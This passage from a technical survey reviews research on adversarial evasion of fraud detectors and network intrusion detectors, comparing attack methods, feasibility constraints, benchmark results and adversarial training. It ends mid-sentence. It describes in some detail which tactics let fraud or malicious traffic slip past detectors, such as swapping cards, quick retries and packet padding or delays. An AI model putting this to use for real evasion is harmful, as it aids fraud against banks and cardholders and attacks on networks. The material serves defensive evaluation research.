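Feedzai, which makes fraud detectors, built the link between raw and aggregated features into both its attack and its training. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), the attack changes only what a fraudster controls and then updates every feature that depends on it. If 1,200 euros were charged to a card in the past hour, including 100 for the current payment, cutting that payment to 50 also cuts the hourly total to 1,150. Working backwards from a desired aggregate to the payments that would produce it is much harder.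 To raise the card's 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12, an attacker would have to move seven other payments into that window, which would change further aggregates.

The attack applies its changes in a fixed order:

1. It changes categories and numbers such as the location directly.
2. It moves the payment by up to a week and updates the aggregates.
3. It sets the amount to between 2% and five times the original and updates the totals and averages.
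4. If it replaces the card, it resets the card's aggregates, so that the count of recent payments returns to 1.

Changing a payment's time is the slow step, because each time window then covers different payments. For aggregates over many payments, such as a large merchant's monthly count, Melo's team looked up the average value at the new hour. For aggregates over few payments, they trained regression models to predict the new values. Dropping the features that these models predicted badly did not noticeably harm the detector.

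They also gave each change a cost, after interviewing fraud experts. All the largest changes together cost 100.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
| New card of the same kind | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The dataset contained about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The true fraud rate is lower, because the sample included every card with a fraud but only 5% of other cards. The detector, a gradient-boosted tree model, caught 58% of frauds at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate payments.

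A random search that tried 500 combinations of changes per payment succeeded on 20% to 80% of frauds, depending on the cost limit. Replacing the card was especially effective, probably because it erases the history that had made the payment suspicious. This changes many aggregates by a large amount at once, so an attack limited to small changes in each feature would miss the tactic, even though the fraudster only has to use another card. A greedy search, which picks the change that lowers the score most at each step, did better than the random search at nearly every cost limit.

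Moderate attacks reduced the detector's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones left it no better than guessing. Training on attacked payments prevented most of the damage but reduced performance on ordinary payments by 4% to 7%. The study covers changes to one payment at a time, so it does not show what a fraudster could achieve by planning a series of payments.

### Testing the same detector under different rules

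FraudBench, the August 2026 benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, uses four public datasets to show how much a robustness result depends on when the test applies the feasibility constraints.

| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD (card payments) | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the features are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
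| LCLD (loans) | 1,340,968 | 20% | Instalment formula, open accounts at most total accounts, valid term |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories and ranges |

Zeng's team attacked the same neural network under three protocols, the last of which has two versions:

- Protocol A runs the gradient attack CAPGD without constraints.
- Protocol B runs the same attack and then discards infeasible records.
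- Protocol C1 repairs each record after every step. On LCLD, it recalculates the instalment. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it sets the category with the largest value to 1 and the others to 0.
- Protocol C2 adds a mutability mask, a list of ones and zeros that multiplies each step, so that features the attacker cannot change stay fixed.

Every attack took ten steps under an L-infinity limit of 0.1. The table gives averages over three random seeds. A feasible flip is a feasible record on which the attack changes the model's decision.

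| Protocol | LCLD: PR-AUC | Feasible flips | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC | Feasible flips | Sparkov: PR-AUC | Feasible flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 | – |
| A: no constraints | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| B: filter afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0 | 0.626 | 0 |
| C1: repair | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.440 | 17.0 |
| C2: repair and mask | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.501 | 13.0 |

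On the loans, an attack that respects the instalment formula from the start finds thousands of feasible flips. Filtering finds fewer than four within the same limit, which makes the model look almost perfectly safe. The PR-AUC of 0.105 means that the attack reversed the ranking almost completely. When a fifth of loans default, the lowest possible value is about 0.11, which occurs when every good loan ranks as riskier than every bad one.

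The PR-AUC after filtering is hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues say they computed it on the feasible altered records, but IEEE-CIS and Sparkov had none. The published values equal those without an attack, so the calculation evidently replaced the infeasible records with the originals. Protocol B's PR-AUC therefore mostly measures the model's performance without an attack.

Flips also count changes in both directions, including good loans that the model starts to reject, so 2,832.3 is not the number of bad loans that would get through.

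### Why the mask helps on one dataset and hurts on another

Fixing more features weakens the attack on IEEE-CIS, as expected, but on LCLD the number of feasible flips rises from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. The published share of flips that are feasible explains the difference, because readers can use it to calculate the total number of flips.

| Dataset and protocol | All flips | Feasible share | Feasible flips |
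|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, repair | About 2,829 | 73.2% | 2,071.0 |
| LCLD, repair and mask | 2,832.3 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS, repair | About 198 | 47.4% | 93.7 |
| IEEE-CIS, repair and mask | 4.3 | 100% | 4.3 |

On the loan data, the mask hardly changes the total number of flips. The borrower's own fields, such as income and loan amount, are enough to change the decisions. The repair step for this data enforces only the instalment formula, so an unmasked attack can still break other rules, for example by giving a borrower more open accounts than total accounts. The mask keeps such values consistent by holding the credit-bureau fields constant.

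On IEEE-CIS, the mask removes nearly all the flips, both feasible and infeasible. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the overlap between the features an attacker can change and those the model relies on. The overlap is large for the loans and small for the online payments.

The repaired attacks on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov could not switch a card type or any other category, even where the mask allowed it. A limit of 0.1 can lower the active category only from 1 to 0.9 and raise another only from 0 to 0.1, so the repair step, which picks the largest value, always restores the original category. Kireev and colleagues found that changing the device, email domain or card evaded detection on more than half of the fraudulent payments in IEEE-CIS. The 4.3 flips measure only the effect of small numerical changes, which are not a fraudster's main option, so they do not show that the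 online payment model is safe.

### Which model looks most robust

Zeng's team compared types of model using Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. It needs no gradients, so it also works on XGBoost. The ensemble averages the fraud probabilities from logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. The table shows PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | No constraints: Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble | Filtered: Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
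|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| LCLD | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the unconstrained ranking reverses completely after filtering, and the neural network drops from first to last. On LCLD, XGBoost ranks first without constraints but the ensemble ranks first after filtering, even though the unconstrained attack flipped 2,836.3 of the ensemble's decisions and only 290.3 of XGBoost's.

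Neither ranking shows which model a bank should choose. The unconstrained ranking includes impossible records, and the filtered ranking is mostly the same as the ranking without an attack. On the three datasets with constraints, the neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores on unaltered records. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer loans, warns that strong performance on unaltered applications does not guarantee resilience to manipulated ones.

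A ranking under constraints would be more useful, but XGBoost has no results under C1 or C2. Zeng's separate comparison of defences does include such results for the ensemble. On IEEE-CIS, the ensemble's PR-AUC under C2 was 0.030, compared with 0.412 for the neural network, although the ensemble had ranked higher under filtering.

Measured robustness also depends on the attack. On CCFD, XGBoost looks the most robust under Square Attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.774. HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, reduced XGBoost's PR-AUC to 0.002. HopSkipJump may have made larger changes to the inputs, but the gap is too wide to call XGBoost robust on this evidence.

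FraudBench runs three seeds, which is few for data this unbalanced. It uses a tenth of each dataset and tests on a fifth of that, leaving about ten frauds in CCFD's test set. The attack's limit of 0.1 applies to standardised features, so if payment amounts have a standard deviation of 200 dollars, the attack can change an amount by at most 20 dollars. Zeng and colleagues call this a stress test and recommend adding limits in money. They have not yet compared their results with MoEvA2 or CAA, which found many feasible evasions that CAPGD missed on other models.

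### What each attempt costs and reveals

MoEvA2 uses the model's scores for about 10,000 candidates per record, and Feedzai's greedy search also uses the model's scores, but a card thief usually learns only whether a payment went through. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, note that a fraudster could learn a detector's behaviour by testing many stolen cards, but would lose some of them by doing so. The detector also changes as the bank adapts it to new customer habits, so what the fraudster has learned goes out of date.

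The 2025 attack FRAUD-RLA is designed around these limits. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and its reward is one point for each accepted payment. For each attempt, it receives a new card and chooses values only for the features it controls. It has no separate testing phase, so each failed guess is a blocked fraudulent payment.

Lunghi and colleagues tested FRAUD-RLA on simulated card payments. The random forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds, and the neural network caught 81%. The table gives the share of FRAUD-RLA's payments that each model accepted. "Aggregates hidden" means that the attacker could neither see nor change features built from the customer's or the payment terminal's history.

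| Detector and setting | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all features controllable | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest, aggregates hidden | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network, all features controllable | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network, aggregates hidden | 80% | 93% | 97% |

When the aggregates were hidden, the forest accepted only slightly more fraud than it does without an attack, while the neural network accepted nearly everything. If the attacker lost a card with every rejection, the first 300 attempts would use up about 228 cards against the forest and 60 against the network. The forest resisted the attack less well on real card payments from 2013. Even though the attacker could not control three quarters of the features, the forest accepted 46% of the first 300 payments and 64% of the first 4,000.

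These rates come from data in which half the payments were fraudulent, and a detector for rare fraud would have a different threshold. The simulation also gives each attempt a fresh history, whereas in a real system, hundreds of attempts from the same devices or at the same shops would raise the counts that the detector uses.

An attacker could avoid using up cards by testing attacks on a substitute model first. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that gradient-based attacks on card payments also worked against models without gradients. A few payments altered using a substitute also got past the production system that Cartella and colleagues tested. But a substitute needs training data, and labelled fraud data are hard for outsiders to get.

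### What human review catches

People usually see only the payments that a detector has flagged as suspicious. Lunghi and colleagues therefore argue that a fraudster does not need to make a payment look normal to a person, as long as it gets past the automatic checks. In the overdraft system that CoEvA2 attacked, employees likewise reviewed only rejected requests.

Manual review matters more when it covers payments that score just below the blocking threshold. At Stripe, for example, a payment whose score drops from 76 to 70 evades the automatic block, but a person may still review it. A test that measures only blocking would count this as a successful attack, so it should also measure how many altered payments score too low for review.

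A bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until months later, when the cardholder disputes it and gets the money back through a chargeback, while the fraudster knows within seconds whether the payment worked. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) warn in *SR-Fraud*, a study from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, that fraudsters adapt before reliable labels arrive, and that short bursts of fraud can cause losses before the next retraining.

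### What fraudsters are known to do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that attackers use simple tactics and that companies therefore give little priority to defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

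Despite the title, Apruzzese and colleagues said in their 2023 presentation that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that they do not, because a payment record does not show how the fraudster chose the amount. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on intrusion detectors, still cites Apruzzese's work for the absence of concrete evidence and adds no new cases.

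Payment logs from 2025 and 2026 show more directly how fraudsters react to a rejection. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26.28 million payment events at Ant International. In one fraudulent series, someone quickly tried several cards at the same amount and then tried again at a lower amount. A rule describing this kind of pattern matched 3.95% of the payment histories that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended in a legitimate payment.

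Quick retries at a fixed amount are about 16 times as common before fraudulent payments as before legitimate ones, but they are a poor fraud signal by themselves. If 100 of 100,000 payments were fraudulent, a rule based on this pattern would match about 4 frauds and 250 legitimate payments. The rule misses 96% of fraud, so these retries are only one tactic among many.

Han and colleagues found similar behaviour in a group of histories that their model had placed close together. Most were evasion cases or legitimate histories that resembled evasion. In this group, the median time between a response from the system and the next adjusted attempt was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours outside it. In one case, the system rejected a payment, and the next attempt used a new card on the same device. After that was also rejected, a third attempt with a different card and device succeeded, 120 seconds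 after the first.

Like a decision-based attack, these fraudsters learn from acceptances and rejections, but they make a handful of attempts instead of thousands, and they switch cards and devices instead of making small changes to numeric features. An evaluator could simulate them by limiting an attack to three to ten attempts, showing it only whether each was accepted or rejected, and updating the aggregates after every attempt.

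Other fraudsters slowly build up routine-looking activity before misusing an account, a tactic Han's team call account warming. This changes the account's history, which FraudBench's threat model treats as largely beyond the attacker's control. A mask that fixes the history features therefore excludes account warming from the test.

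## Network intrusion detectors

A network attacker, like a card fraudster, controls raw events, not the numbers the detector receives. The events are packets, and a monitoring program computes the features of each flow from them. CICFlowMeter, a common choice, outputs counts, sizes, timings and rates, many of which depend on one another. For example, *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) defines packets per second as the packet count divided by the duration.

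### From packets to flow features

In a hypothetical example, a flow carries 2,000 bytes in 5 packets over 4 seconds. The attacker wants to lower its speed from 500 to 400 bytes per second because the detector is less likely to flag slower flows.

| Feature | Original | Speed edited alone | Packets spread out | Bytes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bytes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
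| Duration (seconds) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Bytes per second | 500 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Packets per second | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Mean packet size | 400 | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Mean gap (seconds) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Editing the speed alone gives a vector that no real traffic could match, because 2,000 bytes in 4 seconds is always 500 bytes per second. The other two flows could exist, but they might not work as attacks. Spreading the packets out weakens an attack that depends on speed, such as a flood of requests meant to overwhelm a server. Removing 400 bytes may delete the part of the message that does the damage. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats impossible flows and broken attacks as separate problems, which it calls existence and attack semantics.

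An attacker can also be unable to produce a flow that could exist and would work. If two of a flow's five packets are the server's replies, the attacker cannot choose their size or timing. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) therefore lets the simulated attacker change only 42 of 82 flow features, mainly those that describe what the attacker's own machine sends and when. Even some of these, such as the overall packet-size statistics, depend partly on the victim's replies.

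### Conditions for an attack on real objects

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a problem-space attack. They drew their main examples from software, but the conditions apply equally to traffic:

- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding, padding or delaying packets.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does its job. No general method can prove this, so Pierazzi and colleagues rely on a set of automated tests.
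- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judgement.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever happens before the classifier sees the object. A network device might strip unusual padding, for example.

The attacker then looks for a sequence of transformations T that gives h(φ(T(z))) < t while T(z) meets all four conditions.

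The hard part is getting from a useful change in features to a change in packets. A gradient can suggest a change δ, but no formula turns x + δ back into traffic. The closest workable transformation gives

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η contains the changes to the side-effect features described earlier. In the invented flow, a sixth packet of 100 bytes lowers the mean size from 400 to 350 bytes, but also raises the packet and byte counts. Such side effects may raise or lower the score, and in general the attacker cannot calculate their effect in advance. An attack can still use gradients to choose among transformations. Otherwise, it can mutate real objects at random and learn which mutations help.

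Feature-space tests remain useful to a defender because Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. If an exhaustive search finds no evasion in feature space, no real traffic within the same limits can evade the detector, provided that every feature rule holds for real traffic. But an evasion found in feature space is certain to carry over to the problem space only if the attacker can make every permitted change to the features, which is possible with image pixels but not with network flows.

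Working in problem space guarantees that the altered object exists, but it takes more computation. Pierazzi's team needed a few minutes on average for each Android app, and tests of the app's function can still miss a fault.

### FENCE: changing related features together

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, keep a gradient attack feasible by dividing features into families that must change together. Each step works as follows:

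1. The attack finds the mutable feature with the largest gradient.
2. If the feature belongs to a family, the attack first changes the family's representative feature, such as the number of packets sent.
3. It then updates the dependent features, such as bytes and duration, and keeps them within the limits that the new packet count allows.
4. If the record is now too far from the original, the attack halves the change to the representative feature until the record is back within the distance limit.

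In the MoEvA2 example, crossover produced an impossible flow with 27,000 bytes in 10 packets. FENCE could not produce that record because it would first cap the bytes at 15,000 or raise the packet count.

Some feature families summarize many connections. Suppose the connections on one port sent 100 packets in a minute, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 40 per connection. If the attacker adds two connections of 50 packets each, FENCE raises the total to 200 and the maximum to 50, and leaves the minimum at 5.

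Chernikova and Oprea tested the attack on two neural networks trained on botnet traffic from CTU-13. One network classified single connections, and the other classified one-minute summaries of an internal machine's traffic, divided by port. The attacker could only add traffic, so that the botnet would keep working. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

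| | Single connections | One-minute summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Features the attacker can change | 3 | 432 of 756 |
| F1 score without an attack | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Success rate | 100% | 99% |
| L2 distance at that rate | 2 | 16 |

On single connections, a baseline that changed random features by random amounts succeeded 73% of the time, so the 100% success rate partly reflects a weak detector. On the summaries, the random baselines did poorly. The detector's AUROC was 0.98 without an attack and 0.93 at a distance of 8, but fell to 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked the altered botnet traffic as safer than harmless traffic.

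At L2 distances above 10, every successful attack needed at most 12 added connections. In the published example, the added connections send about 1.3 megabytes in total, which is a more useful measure of the attacker's effort than the L2 distance.

CAPGD, by contrast, had no success on the CTU-13 summaries. FENCE may have succeeded because it recalculates whole families of features, which avoids conflicting penalties, but the two studies also used different networks and distance limits.

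The feasibility of FENCE's attacks still depends on its rules, because Chernikova and Oprea altered records and did not send the traffic. They also assumed that the machine receiving the added connections sends nothing back. But a TCP connection normally carries data only after the other side has replied, so working connections would also change the received-traffic features, which the attack did not change.

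### A2PM: perturbations based on observed values

*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) presents A2PM, a method that learns from existing traffic what to change. It combines two kinds of pattern and keeps a separate set for each type of attack, because a change that suits a password-guessing attack may break a flooding attack.

An interval pattern records the smallest and largest value of a numerical feature, m and M, and adds or subtracts

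(M − m) · r,

where r is a random number, usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If packet sizes range from 40 to 1,440 bytes and r is 0.2, the pattern changes a size of 600 bytes to 320 or 880. It then cuts off any value outside the observed range.

A combination pattern replaces the values of several categorical features at once with a combination that already occurs in the data for that type of attack. The user can lock features such as the protocol, which limits the pattern to combinations that match their values.

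A2PM applies the patterns repeatedly until the model misclassifies the flow or further rounds stop helping. It needs only the model's predictions and, ideally, the feature list. It created 10 flows in about 2 milliseconds on ordinary hardware.

Vitorino and colleagues attacked a neural network and a random forest on two datasets, trying to get malicious flows classified as harmless. On CIC-IDS2017, which simulates an office network, both models started above 99% accuracy on malicious flows. One round of the attack cut this by about 15 percentage points for the neural network and 33 for the forest, and after 50 rounds both had very low accuracy. The models withstood the attack better on IoT-23, which contains traffic from smart devices. The neural network's accuracy fell below 50% only in round 43, and the forest's levelled off at about 86%.

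To judge realism, Vitorino's team picked one flow at random from each dataset and compared its altered versions with the original. The flow from CIC-IDS2017 belonged to Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by keeping many connections open. A2PM made the flow longer and slower, which suits that purpose. Another method, JSMA, added a signal to close the connection and assigned the flow to two destination ports at once.

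The team judged the A2PM flow to be valid traffic, but the flow's published values contradict each other. Multiplying the duration by packets per second gives the number of packets. Dividing the duration by the mean gap between packets and adding one should give the same number, but it doesn't.

| | Original flow | Altered by A2PM |
|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 109.03 | 119.05 |
| Packets per second | 0.0825 | 0.0429 |
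| Mean gap (seconds) | 13.60 | 19.37 |
| Packets according to the speed | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Packets according to the gap | 9.0 | 7.1 |

No flow can have both 5.1 and 7.1 packets. The interval pattern keeps each numerical feature within its range but changes it separately from the others, which breaks the formulas that connect them. A2PM's success rates therefore include flows that could not exist, and Vitorino's team did not measure how many.

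### Optimising misclassification alone

Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation. In a particle swarm, each candidate moves through the feature space, drawn towards the best point it has found and the best point any candidate has found. Both maximise a single objective, the probability that a group of four classifiers assigns to "harmless".

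MoEvA2 also minimises distance and constraint violation, but Alhajjar's team left both out of their objective. They argued that changes need not be minimal because people do not notice large changes in traffic data as they do in images. The search therefore does not favour a few added bytes over the largest permitted value.

Separate rules restrict what the search can change. In NSL-KDD, it can change only 29 features, and most of those can only increase. It changes two rates together because they must add up to 1. These rules prevent some impossible records, but a record can still violate other relations between features.

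Alhajjar's team tested the altered records on the four classifiers that guided the search and on seven others. They also tested a generative network and a baseline of random changes. The table averages the published shares of malicious records that the classifiers labelled as normal.

| Method | Four classifiers in the search | Seven other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39.5% | 35.3% |
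| Random changes | 71.8% | 50.6% |
| Particle swarm | 80.9% | 43.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Generative network | 68.7% | 65.1% |

More than a third of the malicious records evaded detection before any attack, so the evasion rates overstate what the methods added. Against the seven other classifiers, the genetic algorithm barely beat random changes and the particle swarm did worse. Some attacks made the records easier to detect. Gradient boosting missed 32.0% of the original malicious records, but only 6.5% after the genetic algorithm changed them and 1.0% after the particle swarm did. A high score on the classifiers used in the search was therefore a poor guide to evading other classifiers, leaving aside whether the results would hold on real traffic.

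### What enforcing the rules changes

The results of two recent studies seem to conflict on how much feasibility constraints weaken attacks on intrusion detectors. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attacks on NSL-KDD and filtered out invalid records. Up to 80.3% of the records were invalid, and filtering reduced the measured severity of most attacks by 52% to nearly 100%.

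Zaro attacked four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and checked whether the flows satisfied eight formulas, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. Every unaltered test flow satisfied all eight. On average, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke each formula, depending on the attack. But when Zaro recalculated the dependent features after every step, detection hardly changed.

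The table shows the share of attacked flows that each model still detected when its threshold was set to flag about 1% of harmless flows. The moderate limit allows changes that roughly double a typical feature. The large limit allows about a fivefold change. Its columns cover a single score-based attack.

| Detector | Moderate limit: no repair | Repair | Large limit: no repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
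| Random forest | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 94.3% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 93.2% | 66.7% | 65.6% |

The studies differ mainly in when they apply the rules. Grini's team discarded invalid records after the attack, while Zaro let the attack try to correct them. These approaches resemble filtering and repair in FraudBench. The share of altered flows that break the rules therefore does not measure how many evasions would be lost by an attack that tries to correct invalid records. For one convolutional network, four of the seven attacks in Grini's study produced no valid records. Grini's team takes this as a sign that complex models are more robust, but it may only show that these attacks ignore the rules.

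Zaro also used an exact solver to search for evasions of the tree models. Within the moderate limit, the solver proved that at least 99.8% of the tested flows could not evade the random forest, and the figure for XGBoost rounds to 100%. The result of Pierazzi and colleagues implies that these guarantees also hold for any real traffic within the same limits.

The limits are debatable, though. Zaro held all TCP flags constant, although an attacker's machine sets the flags on its own packets. A2PM, which could change flags and the features of server replies, had defeated a random forest on an earlier version of the same dataset. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the size of the changes, but Zaro suggests that the tree models resist attack because they rely on features the attacker can't control.

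Zaro acknowledges that recalculating eight formulas still does not prove that a matching sequence of packets exists. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) describes its own results as feature-level only.

### From altered features to real packets

PLAA (You et al.) builds each flow packet by packet, so it doesn't need to map features back to traffic. It uses reinforcement learning to choose each packet's size, timing and flags, which determine the flow's features. The reward also covers requirements for each type of attack, such as high speed for a flood. Meeting these requirements makes the attack more likely to still work, but only a test against a target can confirm that it does. PLAA evaded detectors on three datasets 92.78% of the time on average.

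An attack may stop working when it is converted back into packets, even if the mapping can be inverted. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) uses the PANDA attack as a test case. PANDA turns packets into an image and changes only the bits that encode the gaps between packets. The image evades the detector, but when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as a packet file and read it back in, the detector's scores returned almost to those of the original malicious traffic.

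The cause is rounding. A packet file stores times in whole microseconds, and each packet must come after the previous one. In the published formula, a step of 0.5 moves every altered bit to exactly 0.5, but a real bit must be 0 or 1. Bunzel and Siwakoti do not report what share of the evasions survived, but their result shows that most evasions that succeed in memory can be lost before anyone sends a packet.

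Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) tested replayed traffic directly in *NetGuise*, which aims to evade censorship by making blocked traffic look like a specific permitted application. They padded or delayed the first 30 packets of a connection. When they replayed the altered flows in a test network, 80.1% passed as the chosen application, compared with 3.2% of unaltered flows. The 80.1% rate is close to the average rates of 82% to 86% they calculated on three datasets without replay, so most of these attacks still worked when replayed.

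That result assumes that the attack has access to all 30 packets before it changes the first one, which is not possible in live traffic. When the attack had to finalize each packet before receiving the next, its success rate fell sharply.

| Dataset | All 30 packets known in advance | One packet at a time |
|---|---|---|
| VANT (VPN traffic) | 82.0% | 33.2% |
| UTMobileNet (mobile traffic) | 81.8% | 5.6% |

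Wu and colleagues also checked whether earlier attacks produced valid packet sequences. One attack produced them for 52.7% of flows and another for 78.5%, while a method that uses a constraint solver reached 100%.

The replay result may not apply to intrusion detection. NetGuise needs a cooperating machine at each end of the connection, which a botnet might have but someone scanning a stranger's server does not. Imitating one particular application is also a stricter goal than appearing harmless. No comparable replay rates are available for FENCE, A2PM or the attacks by Alhajjar's team, so their success rates cannot be reliably converted into rates for real traffic.

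The success of an evasion attempt also depends on the type of traffic. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) changed only the timing of packets in industrial networks. This reduced detection for flows with enough packets but left other kinds of attack almost unaffected. An average success rate can hide such differences, so evaluators should report results separately for each type of attack.

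A defender can also generate new attack traffic instead of altering features. *ConCap* (2025) presents a tool for this and uses it to test five types of classifier, trained on two standard datasets, against attacks on three known software vulnerabilities. The flows come from actual traffic, so they are necessarily feasible.

Zaro retrained each detector without one family of attacks, such as port scans, and tested it on that family. The random forest and XGBoost each detected at least 99.7% of known attacks altered within the moderate limit. On the families left out of training, average detection fell to 76.2% for the random forest and 40.2% for XGBoost. An attacker who cannot disguise a known attack may therefore do better by switching to one the detector was not trained on, a danger that tests with small perturbations miss.

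## Training and designing detectors against feasible attacks

A tester who has found feasible evasions can add them to the detector's training data with the correct label, malicious. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish three ways of doing this:

- Adversarial retraining runs an attack once, adds the results to the original data and trains the detector again. It works for any model, including random forests.
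- Adversarial training creates new examples throughout training, always against the current version of the model.
- Adversarial fine-tuning starts with ordinary training and uses adversarial examples only in the last rounds, which saves time.

Adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where Δ is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is an attack on one record, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to withstand it. To train only on feasible attacks, Δ has to exclude every change that breaks a domain constraint.

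That makes the inner step slow. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments, MoEvA2 needed 36 seconds per malware file, so one pass over 100,000 files would take 1,000 hours. An unconstrained gradient attack needed 0.002 seconds per file.

### Retraining on MoEvA2's examples

For each detector, Simonetto and colleagues ran MoEvA2 on malicious training records that the detector had caught, then retrained the detector on the results. They then attacked the retrained detector with a new MoEvA2 search on test records. This second attack could move records four times as far as the first, for instance 0.2 instead of 0.05 on the Lending Club loans (LCLD).

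| Detector | MoEvA2's success before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loans (LCLD) | 97.48% | 85.20% |
| Neural network, botnets (CTU-13) | 100% | 0.8% |
| Random forest, loans (LCLD) | 41.51% | 3.90% |
| Random forest, botnets (CTU-13) | 5.41% | 4.67% |
| Random forest, malware | 39.30% | 37.69% |
| Random forest, phishing URLs | 31.89% | 22.14% |

Retraining almost completely protected the botnet network and hardly helped the malware forest. The loan network was still easy to evade, but the search took about 100 generations to reach a success rate of 84%, compared with 12 before retraining.

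To compare MoEvA2 and the gradient attack C-PGD fairly as sources of training data, Simonetto's team used only loans for which both attacks had found an example, which limited the data for retraining the loan network. After the network was retrained on C-PGD's examples, MoEvA2 still succeeded 94.90% of the time, and the small benefit shrank as the search ran longer. In a later run with about three times as many MoEvA2 examples (94,000), the success rate fell to 82.00%.

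The loan forest's 3.90% may be too optimistic. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* found that records made to fool a neural network evaded a loan forest far more often than records found by searching against the forest directly. Simonetto's team did not test the retrained forest against such transferred records.

### The bank's retrained forest

After retraining, CoEvA2, the weighted-sum attack on the bank's overdraft system, found no valid adversarial examples. Ghamizi and colleagues added 4,000 adversarial requests to the training data, then attacked the new forest from 4,000 rejected requests they had not used before. With that many attempts, the attack's true success rate on the new forest is very probably below 0.1%.

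However, the result covers only this attack with these settings. The 4,000 training examples must be variants of a few hundred requests, since CoEvA2 had succeeded on only 8.45% of its first 4,000 requests. In those successful runs, CoEvA2's objective had always pushed the requested overdraft to the maximum the system authorises, so the retrained forest may simply have learned to reject requests for the maximum. An attacker who asked for a smaller overdraft might still get through. A second attack with a cap on the amount would have tested this.

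Ghamizi's team did not report the retrained forest's accuracy on ordinary requests. They ran it alongside the original model, and when the original approved an overdraft that the retrained one rejected, they treated the request as a likely attack. In all other cases, they advised following the original model.

### Engineered constraints

Simonetto and colleagues also tried to make feasible attacks harder by adding constraints of their own. Their method picks two important features, f₁ and f₂, and adds a third:

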